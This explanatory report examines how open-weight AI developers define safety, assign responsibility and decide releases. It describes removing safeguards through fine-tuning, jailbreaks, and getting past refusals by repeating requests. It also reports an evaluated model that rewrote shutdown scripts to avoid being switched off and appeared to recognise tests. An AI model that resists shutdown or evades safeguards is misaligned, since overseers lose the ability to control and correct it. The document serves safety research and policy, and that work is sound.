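# How developers of open AI models define safety, assign responsibility for it and set criteria for release

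## What an open model release is, and why it cannot be undone

An open model release is the publication of a trained AI model as a set of files that anyone can download, run and change. The files hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce these numbers through training, in which a program starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, states that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most of the result of that spending is contained in the weights. Someone who has the files, suitable computers and standard software can run and change the model without anything further from the developer.

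Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It changes the same numbers at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to train that assistant to decline dangerous requests. A law firm might use it to adapt a model to legal drafting. Fine-tuning works equally well for anyone who has the weights, whatever they want the model to do.

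Most people have only hosted access to a model, which means that it runs on a company's computers and they send it requests through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software can call the model). Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example), but the weights stay on the company's machines. When users download the weights, they run the model on hardware that they own or rent, and the developer is no longer involved in running it.

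### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. An artifact is anything a developer releases, such as a set of weights, a dataset, code or a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

Fully open models are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a description of the training data detailed enough for others to build a similar system. None of the sixteen supplied one. Outside that group, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle releases the same materials for its OLMo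 models. Company announcements can blur the distinction between open weights and a fully open model. When Amazon (2026) introduced its Ergo model on 1 December, it used the phrase "a fully open-weights model", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for "fully open".

Outsiders studying a model's safety can test what it does if they have only the weights. If they also have the data and code, they can investigate why it behaves that way, for example by checking whether a dangerous subject appeared in the training text. Some open-weight models have licences that restrict their use. These licences create legal duties for anyone who downloads the files, but they do not physically prevent prohibited uses.

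### What protects a hosted model, and what a download leaves behind

A hosted model usually has two layers of protection. The first is built-in safeguards, which are part of the weights. The most common is refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The second is service guardrails, which are programs and procedures around the model. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, identity checks on customers, and the power to close an account.

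The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 model both through its own service and as a download, so R1 shows what happens to each layer. Suppose someone asks it for help writing malicious software. On the company's website, the request goes to DeepSeek's servers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that an external risk control system operates there in addition to the model's own safety. If the model fails to refuse, that system may still catch the exchange, and the company can act against the account. If the same person runs R1 from a downloaded file, the refusal training remains because it is in the weights, but the risk control system is absent because it runs only on DeepSeek's servers. Nobody at the company sees the request, and the user can rephrase it indefinitely or fine-tune the refusals away.

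DeepSeek's researchers thought the risk control system made enough difference to report R1's safety results both with and without it. For other companies' models, they gave results that cover the model and its risk controls together. Anyone who wants to know how the downloaded model behaves needs R1's results without risk control, and should be careful when comparing them with the scores of a rival model that had its filters on.

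A developer can publish filters together with the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable to release, but adds that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. They help honest users, such as a business that needs a ready-made filter for a product built on the model, but barely hinder people determined to misuse it.

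Built-in safeguards take a little more effort to remove. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's protections. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't necessary. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few requests during hacking tests published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The testers got past the refusals by repeating the requests a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

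Users can also get around the refusals of hosted models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to evade safeguards, and researchers have weakened these models' safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. But a company that discovers such an attack on a hosted model can respond to it. Bengio and colleagues also note that many users of open-weight models lack both the skill and the incentive to remove protections, and they worry instead about the few who are highly motivated. Image generation already gives grounds for this concern. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

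Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never acquires it, looks like a more durable built-in protection than teaching the model to withhold it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, in one case using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. They also describe a case, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which filtering proved ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole scientific domains than for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

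### A step in one direction

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If evaluators had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to switch or disabled the copies they already had.

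A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer push an update to every user. It cannot monitor use, since it no longer sees requests or knows who is making them, and much of what happens to the model afterwards becomes hard to trace. It also cannot revoke access, either from one abusive user or from everyone. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not stop people who kept a copy or who find one uploaded elsewhere. Products built on the model inherit its flaws, and their makers may never install a fix.

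A developer can open a closed model at any time, but cannot close a model once its weights are published. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a closed model in October 2026, for example, and published its weights on 4 November. Waiting delays the benefits for everyone who would have used the weights, but it lets the developer decide later, with more evidence.

Developers of closed models keep that option only while the weights stay secret, because stolen weights cannot be recovered any more than published ones can. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they judged that some companies' security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

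### Why developers publish weights anyway

The permanence that worries safety researchers is also one reason users want open models. A company that builds on a hosted model depends on a supplier that can change the model, raise its price or retire it. Downloaded weights stay as they are, and AISI counts this among the benefits of open models, along with private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and paying only for computing. Hospitals, banks and government offices can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Amazon gives similar reasons for releasing Ergo, saying that customers want to run models on their own hardware and customise them with their own data. AISI's agreement on these points carries more weight because, unlike Amazon, it has nothing to sell.

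Open models can also be cheaper to use, which helps both small hospitals and criminals. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, closed models from the American company Anthropic. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

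Open models also help people whom the market for hosted models serves poorly. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Most groups like these couldn't afford to train a large model from scratch, but they can afford to adapt an existing one.

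Open release also helps researchers. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 allowed independent researchers to study a model close to the frontier. More outside scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a model's flaws, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. They conclude that the benefits may outweigh the added risk where a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, so the argument over open release depends heavily on how capable open models have become.

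### Who publishes models, and how far they trail

Most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) found that state support was a substantial but not the only cause of the rise of Chinese open models, and that it was still uncertain whether the companies' various ways of earning money from free weights would last. In the United States, large companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI have published weights, and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab launched an open-weight model in July 2026. In Europe, the French company Mistral publishes weights. Fewer developers are research institutes or public consortia, but these supply most of the fully open models. Many developers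 have both open and closed models. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed.

The newest general estimate of how far open models are behind closed ones is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December 2026. It takes the scores of leading open-weight models on an index that combines many tests, and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights were released. Laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap to the best model in existence is probably larger.

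Other general estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. But the gap varies widely between tests. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on one software engineering test, with 77.9% against about 71% each, but scored barely half as much as GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. On a private set of tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Ergo beat every other open-weight model on these tasks, but Amazon chose them, so the ranking among open models calls for some caution. The deficit against closed models is more believable, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it.

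The lag matters most immediately for hacking ability, where it appears to be somewhat longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave that figure for GLM-5.3. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held while absolute ability had risen. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither completed the hardest. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

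AISI treats the lag as preparation time, a few months in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Open developers can also use the lag to anticipate what they will face. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An open-weight developer that reaches the same level some months later has to manage without service guardrails. It can argue from marginal risk (the risk that a release adds to what is already possible) by pointing out that comparable models already exist, but it cannot plan on fixing a mistake after release.

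Nearly all of the safety work on an open model therefore has to happen before publication. The developer needs to define what "safe" means for the model and make someone responsible for applying that definition. It also needs to set a threshold, a level of capability or risk that calls for extra safeguards or a halt, and test whether the model crosses it. The developer then decides whether to publish the model, widen access in steps or hold it back, and records its reasoning so that outsiders can check it. Monitoring after publication can at most inform the next release, because the weights are already on other people's computers.

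## What "safety" covers: which harms, which artifact and in what configuration

AI developers have no agreed definition of a safe model. As Ai2 noted in *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024), this makes it hard even to know how to approach the problem. Before calling a model "safe" in a release decision, a developer has to specify which harms it means, which artifact it is describing and under what conditions of use the claim should hold. Refusal tests of a hosted chatbot, for instance, can show how well the chatbot refuses harmful requests, but not whether the training data contains medical records or what a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

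### Which harms count

Harm is hard to define partly because it depends on context. Ai2 contrasts asking how to kill the lights in a room with asking how to kill a person in it. A filter that blocks the word "kill" blocks both questions. Cultures also differ on what a model may appropriately say, but much of the research on toxic language has used only English.

Ai2 responded with four principles. It treats safety as a technical problem, so researchers first need to understand what a model has learned and then build safety into every stage from the data to the evaluation. It holds that this research must be done in the open so that people outside the institute can contribute. It regards safety as continuous work, partly because developers are still learning when people expect a model to decline a request. It also wants the research to cover many languages and cultures. One of its datasets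 contains 425,000 prompts of varying toxicity in 17 languages.

These principles are useful for planning research but give little help with a release decision, because none of them names a harm serious enough to keep a model unpublished. Ai2 extended the argument for openness in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), writing that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints and evaluations behind a model to assess claims about its safety. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, for example, used the weights and training data of Ai2's Olmo models to study demographic bias in clinical applications. Such openness makes a developer's safety claims easier to check without making a particular model safe, and outsiders may find a serious flaw only after thousands of people have the files.

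Ai2 drew up a list of harms in 2023, when it designed licences for its planned OLMo releases. In *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, Dumas, Nam and colleagues describe six kinds. A model can reproduce the discrimination and toxic language in its training text, reveal private or dangerous information, or state falsehoods. People can use it for fraud or cyberattacks. Users who chat with it may trust it too much or give away sensitive information about themselves. The sixth kind covers environmental harm and the social inequality that results when widely used products benefit some groups much more than others.

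Most of these harms are ordinary, such as a pensioner receiving a convincing fraudulent email or an unhappy teenager taking a chatbot's advice too seriously. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. That update would probably count as a safety failure on Ai2's list, since flattery can lead people to trust a model too much.

DeepSeek's policy on managing "systemic risk", a 12-page summary published on 3 December 2026, covers only severe harms: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company points to growing research suggesting that the most advanced general-purpose models may already have the potential to cause harm on a systemic scale, the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). 刘 (2026) gives more of the reasoning in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for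 the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AI makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier for people who previously lacked the skill, for example by helping them design a weapon. The policy includes manipulation because a model could use persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale.

GPT-4o's flattery of users does not fit neatly into these four domains. It happened one user at a time, so it is not obviously large-scale manipulation, although a very large number of people used the model. DeepSeek's policy covers only systemic risk, so the company may deal with everyday harms under other rules. But those harms play no part in the three tiers the company uses to decide whether it can publish a model's weights.

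### Being able to cause harm and being inclined to

According to 刘, DeepSeek considers that a model's risk depends not only on its capabilities but also on its behavioural tendencies, the resources it can call on and the setting in which people use it. For example, a model that can deceive people is a different case if it also tends to do so.

The company therefore evaluates each domain in a fixed order, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News. Evaluators first establish what the model can do, then examine whether it is inclined to do it, and finally consider whether the protections available in the planned release channel reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level.

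An outside evaluation of a DeepSeek model shows why it is worth separating these. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) a week before the policy appeared. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to revise the findings. The evaluators found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. However, it showed a worrying tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts, which allowed it to avoid being switched off. It did this in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Measuring only capability would have missed this behaviour, and testing only the guarded service would have underestimated it.

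The model was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor, in that its attempts were easier to spot. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor did, but still clearly less often than other companies' models. An overall manipulation score would have hidden that remaining weakness.

Capability and inclination are both easy to mismeasure. A model that refuses to attempt a capability test looks incapable, so Concordia AI searched its logs for refusals. Inclination is harder to measure because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The evaluators saw frequent signs of such recognition in the shutdown test and in another common test of misbehaviour, and they advise caution about both sets of results. The 40% figure could be too low if the model behaved better because it recognised the test, or too high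 if it treated an obviously artificial scenario as fiction.

Evidence about inclination is also weaker for an open-weight developer because fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving its capabilities intact. For cyberattacks and biological risks, where the danger comes mainly from people with harmful aims, a developer should therefore give little weight to a finding that the model tends to refuse them. Inclination matters more for loss of control, where the harm does not require a malicious user. Most people who download a model have no reason to train it to resist shutdown, so whatever tendency it had at release will probably remain.

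### A disagreement about loss of control

DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 reports that the company includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI systems.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, as guidance for companies that publish powerful open-weight models. They list two groups of risks, misuse and accidents, and deliberately leave out loss of control. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent because developers cannot see how people use the model, well-resourced attackers need less effort, anyone can tamper with safeguards, and nobody can enforce labels on AI-generated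 content. Accidents can occur because fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model can spread to many products built on it.

Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than keeping a model proprietary. They intend to add it if such evidence appears. They leave out "systemic risks" for the same reason, but they must mean something different by the term than DeepSeek does, since cyberattacks and biological threats are central to their framework.

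DeepSeek includes loss of control because its policy covers risks throughout the life of its models and applies to hosted services as well as published weights. A policy of that scope has to include any severe risk a model might pose, whether or not openness increases it, whereas Tse and colleagues list only risks that openness changes.

In practice the two positions are closer than the lists suggest. Tse and colleagues keep red lines for loss of control, taken from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and would suspend the release of a model that crossed one. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from the same framework. Both would therefore treat a model that humans could not control as unfit for release.

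They still differ on whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely. Concordia AI's own shutdown test gives some reason to think it does, because the model rewrote the scripts more than three times as often without guardrails, and downloaded weights do not include the guardrails that a hosting service adds. Brian Tse, Weibing Wang and Yuan Cheng helped write both the framework and that evaluation. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It defines loss of control as emerging only when a model has a misaligned motive, can cause harm and evades monitoring, all at the same time. A company can monitor its hosted model continuously, but a downloaded copy may run with no monitoring at all, in which case the model needs no skill at evasion.

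This evidence is suggestive at best. Rewriting a script in a test environment is far from escaping human control, the model often seemed to recognise the test, and the person who runs a downloaded model can still switch off the computer. Open weights also let independent researchers study the internal workings of models, which may help them detect such tendencies earlier. Tse and colleagues were probably right that the evidence was not substantial, but a developer using their list as a checklist could easily overlook the red lines elsewhere in the document, and testing for loss of control costs little compared with training a frontier model. DeepSeek's choice seems more prudent for a company's own release policy.

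A company may list a harm without having a way to reduce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published safety policies and found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of their plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%.

### Weights, checkpoints, data and code

DeepSeek's policy applies to models, whether published as weights or offered as hosted services. A developer of fully open models also publishes several other kinds of artifact, and a test designed for one kind can be meaningless for another.

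Weights need capability tests, because the main danger is what someone can do with the model. The developer also has to check whether the model repeats private information from its training text. Datasets raise the privacy problem more directly, since anyone can read and search them. Dumas and colleagues compare a dataset of public information with one of health data. Under conventional practice both would have the same licence, though the possible harm is very different.

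Hazardous text needs its own criterion. Suppose a developer removes detailed material on dangerous pathogens from a model's training data, then publishes the complete collection, including the removed documents, for transparency. Anyone could then train the model on the missing material. They may not even need to train it. Tse and colleagues note that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied while it is running, for example through a document search tool. The model would pass its capability test, but the published dataset would undo much of the benefit of filtering. The additional risk is smaller if the documents are already easy to find online, although a sorted and labelled collection still saves an attacker time.

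Intermediate checkpoints are easy to overlook because developers usually test the finished model. A checkpoint from late in pretraining may have almost all of the final model's knowledge but none of its refusal training. An attacker could remove the refusals from the final model anyway, so this checkpoint mainly saves effort. It adds more risk if the developer later tried to make the model forget something dangerous, because the checkpoint still contains that knowledge in full. Very early checkpoints may be too weak to matter, but a developer has to test the most capable ones separately, or at least show that the tests on the final model also covered their capabilities.

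Withholding checkpoints limits research. Ai2 describes how a team from Arb Research and several universities studied Olmo 3's checkpoints together with the data behind them. The team showed that reworded copies of test questions can make a model seem to have improved more than it really has. Such findings matter to anyone who relies on test scores to judge safety.

Code usually presents less risk, since a training program cannot produce a capable model without data and large amounts of computing. One exception is WildTeaming, a program published by Ai2 that automatically finds and reproduces the methods people use to get past a model's safeguards. Ai2 reported that it could find up to 4.5 times as many unique successful attacks as earlier systems. Ai2 used it to build 262,000 safety training examples, but the program could also help someone attack a model not yet trained on those examples.

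### How Ai2 graded artifacts by risk

Dumas and colleagues assumed that an artifact's type does not determine how dangerous it is. In 2023 a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists at Ai2 assessed the artifacts the institute planned to release with OLMo. They estimated how likely each artifact was to cause the six kinds of harm on Ai2's list, and how serious the effect would be. They combined this harm score with other considerations, such as how new and unusual the artifact was, to place each artifact in a low, medium or high risk class.

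Each class had its own version of the ImpACT licence, named after Ai2's values of impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency. The licences covered datasets and models. Code had ordinary open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, and hosted services had separate terms. Ai2 distinguished the original artifact from its derivatives, such as a modified dataset, a fine-tuned model or a new model trained on the data.

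| What the licence allowed | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the artifact and making derivatives for internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Passing on the original artifact | Yes | No | No |
| Passing on derivatives | Yes | Yes | No |

All three licences prohibited certain uses, and anyone allowed to pass on an artifact or derivative had to pass on those prohibitions with it. Ai2 also asked people to publish a short report on a derivative's purpose, data, funding and energy use before releasing it. If someone broke the rules on use and did not resolve the matter within 30 days, Ai2 could name them on its website. Dumas and colleagues expected these social pressures to be more effective than lawsuits because AI licence terms are technically difficult to enforce.

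The scheme usefully made Ai2 consider each artifact separately. Its weakness was that even the high-risk licence let people obtain the artifact and use it privately, because the grade affected only who could legally pass it on. That is reasonable for a dataset with some toxic language, but it would be a poor way to manage a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a person with that aim would ignore the licence and would not need to share the model.

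By August 2024, however, Ai2 was saying that it made all elements of its development process, including OLMo and its Dolma training dataset, available under "permissive licenses". The term normally means licences with few conditions, such as those Ai2 had used for code in 2023. It does not fit a scheme that forbids people to pass on a medium-risk dataset, so Ai2 appears to have moved away from risk-graded licences for its main releases. By then it had also set up a Safety Committee and a Safety Review Board to review research at the institute. Its July 2026 essay called openness "more than a licensing choice" but named neither a licence nor a review body. These statements do not show whether a risk grade still affects what Ai2 publishes.

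### Safe as served and safe as downloaded

Even after a developer has chosen which harms and which artifact to test, the result of a safety test depends on how the model is configured. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with and without additional guardrails. The model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models when it had the guardrails, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

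The difference grew when the evaluators used jailbreaks adapted to the model's responses. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. Evidence that DeepSeek's hosted model resists most attempts to obtain dangerous biological information is therefore not evidence that the downloaded model does.

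DeepSeek has built this distinction into its policy. ChinaTechNews reports that hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. 赵 adds that before publishing a model, the company must test it with the service guardrails switched off, to approximate its condition once outsiders have the weights.

Testing an open-weight model with its guardrails off shows only how it behaves before anyone modifies it. Concordia AI's unguarded results have this limit because it ran its tests through an API, without access to the weights. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight developer should instead assess the capability that a well-resourced person could extract through fine-tuning. They suggest that a hosted model can reasonably be judged as the provider intends to run it. They also point out that very few people need to do the modification, because one professional team can strip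 out the safeguards and upload a version that ordinary users can download without any special skill.

A model can also become less safe without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safeguards. A law firm that adapts an open model to legal drafting may therefore make it less safe than the version its developer tested. The firm might also connect the model to its email and files, resources the model lacked in the test. The developer cannot test every such configuration, but it can test a few likely ones and tell users which ones its results cover.

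The protections that remain after a download are mostly informational. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's direct measures at the time of an open release include a model card, a technical report where appropriate, and licence and acceptable-use terms that address the harms in its four domains. These can help an honest company use the model carefully. But the legal terms may have little force, because DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no restrictions on use.

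### What a narrow definition misses and what a broad one costs

A short list of severe harms leaves out some misuse that is already happening. For example, none of DeepSeek's four domains covers the synthetic child sexual abuse material that people make with modified image models. A developer of image models could adopt the same four domains, pass every test and still publish a model that offenders would find useful. The tests would also miss biased medical advice and fraud below the scale of a major cyberattack.

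A fixed list can also miss severe harms that nobody has yet thought of, including those that new capabilities may bring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies generally focus on named domains and lack a process for identifying risks outside them. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a team effort to find new ones. The same assessment found that published research contains methods for this kind of open-ended search, but that companies have generally not committed to using them. An open-weight developer has more reason than most to commit to them, because it cannot withdraw a model when an unexpected harm appears.

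Broad definitions are harder to apply. Any model trained on ordinary human writing will produce some falsehoods and some prejudiced text, so a rule against releasing models with these faults would stop every release. A developer would have to decide how much of each to allow, and people in different countries would reasonably disagree. Some of the harms on Ai2's 2023 list, such as greater social inequality, depend mainly on who adopts the model and why, which the developer cannot measure before release. Broad rules can also make a model less useful, as with the filter that blocks a question about killing the lights.

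Combining many harms into one grade could also let good results on toxicity and misinformation offset a dangerous capability in biology, so that the artifact ends up in the medium class. According to 赵, DeepSeek avoids this by assessing each domain separately and ignoring the model's overall ranking.

A developer can use a short list of severe harms, each with its own limit, to decide whether to stop a release, and a much longer list to decide what to test, fix and disclose. If a model has a fault from the longer list, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm, the developer would usually train it further before publication. This works only if the developer can move a harm to the short list when new evidence shows that it is more serious than expected. A company that makes image models should include sexual abuse material on the short list from the start.

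## Who is responsible for safety, and who can approve or stop a release

Someone has to keep these lists, decide when a harm moves from the long one to the short one, and check each finished model against both. Responsibility for safety involves at least four jobs, though people often speak of a single person or team who "owns" it. The first is to write the standard, which sets out the harms that count and the limits a model must stay within. The second is to choose and run the tests. The third is to approve the release or stop it. The fourth is to watch what people do with the model after publication, because the next version of the standard should reflect what went wrong.

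The jobs involved in safety call for different people. A developer needs someone who knows how people make biological weapons to set a sensible limit for biological risk, and engineers who can get the best possible performance out of a model to test it against that limit. The person who approves a release needs enough authority to delay a launch. Monitoring an open-weight model is slow work because the developer sees no requests and has to look for modified copies, outside research and reports of misuse. If a company says only that its safety team is responsible for safety, outsiders cannot tell which of these jobs the team does.

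### Doing the work, answering for it and being able to stop it

Testing a model, being accountable for the test and having the power to stop a release can fall to different people. Suppose an engineer tests a new open-weight model with its refusals removed and finds that it gives beginners better help with a dangerous laboratory technique than any model they could already download. Her head of safety is accountable for the test, so he has to explain himself if it missed something worse. Neither of them has a veto unless they can stop the head of product from publishing the weights. Without a veto, the head of safety may be blamed for a release he could not prevent.

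If a committee must approve a release in advance, the weights stay private until it does, but if it can only intervene, the release goes ahead unless its members notice a problem in time. The difference is modest for a hosted model, because the company can withdraw it a few days later, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update. Intervening after weights are published achieves very little, so an open-weight developer has much more reason to require approval in advance.

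METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for company safety policies, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It divides responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and assurance. Roughly, an executive owns a risk and answers for it, support staff help manage it, assurance staff check that the controls work, and a board or similar body oversees them all. METR took most of the template from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and warns that it does not consider the result state of the art. The division is still useful because it assigns owning a risk and checking it to different people.

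The template also includes commitments to qualified evaluators, adequate resources and a healthy attitude to risk. These determine whether people can do their jobs. Even an independent evaluation team is unlikely to find much if it receives a model two days before launch.

### DeepSeek's ethics committee

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy gives the power of approval to its AI Technology Ethics Committee, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes as newly established. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons. Members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary.

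Whether the committee must approve an open release depends on how DeepSeek grades the model in each of its four risk domains. L1 means that the model is weaker in that domain than the strongest open-weight model. L2 means that it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the leading closed ones, and L3 means that it has caught up with those too. The committee must approve the publication of any weights graded L2 or L3. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek can release a model at L1 under standard procedures.

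Whoever assigns the grade therefore also decides whether the committee reviews the model. Suppose DeepSeek's next model falls slightly short of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in every domain. It would be graded L1 throughout, and the company could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment without asking the committee. An evaluator who slightly underestimated a model's abilities, by mistake or under pressure, could keep it from reaching the committee. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, which leaves more room for such errors. DeepSeek could reduce the problem by having the committee confirm the grade of any model close to the boundary.

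ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek requires strict organisational independence between the teams that evaluate safety and the teams that manage releases. This would be a valuable protection against evaluators adjusting their results to suit a release, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the committee's membership, since neither Yicai Global nor TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) mentions it. Even if the report is accurate, the evaluation team could still answer to the head of model development, and so lack independence from the people who trained the model.

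The committee's membership raises a similar problem. People from the model and product teams have knowledge the committee needs, but they would also be judging their own work. If the committee had seven members, one from each team, those from model, product, operations and management could outvote those from security, legal and policy by four to three. The actual balance may be different, and the effect depends heavily on the voting rule, which none of these outlets reports. One security specialist could stop a release if approval had to be unanimous, but a simple majority could approve it even if the more cautious security, legal and policy teams all objected.

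Yicai Global also reports that the committee will both oversee the risk policy and implement it. METR's template assigns these functions to different people. If DeepSeek carries out its policy badly, the committee that should notice the failure will be partly responsible for it. A small company may accept this overlap to avoid creating another committee, but DeepSeek now has more influence than a small company.

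Chinese regulation probably explains part of the arrangement. The *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft from China's industry ministry and other agencies, requires organisations that create AI models to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work to one. The committee must confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. China issued a final trial version in April 2026, eight months before DeepSeek announced its committee.

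If the same committee also does the review the regulation requires, its members may have to consider political acceptability as well as hacking and biological weapons. They could then stop a release for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek's four domains, or spend much of their time on matters with little connection to severe harm. A legal duty does have one advantage for safety, because a company that must have an ethics committee cannot quietly abolish it when it becomes inconvenient.

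### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board

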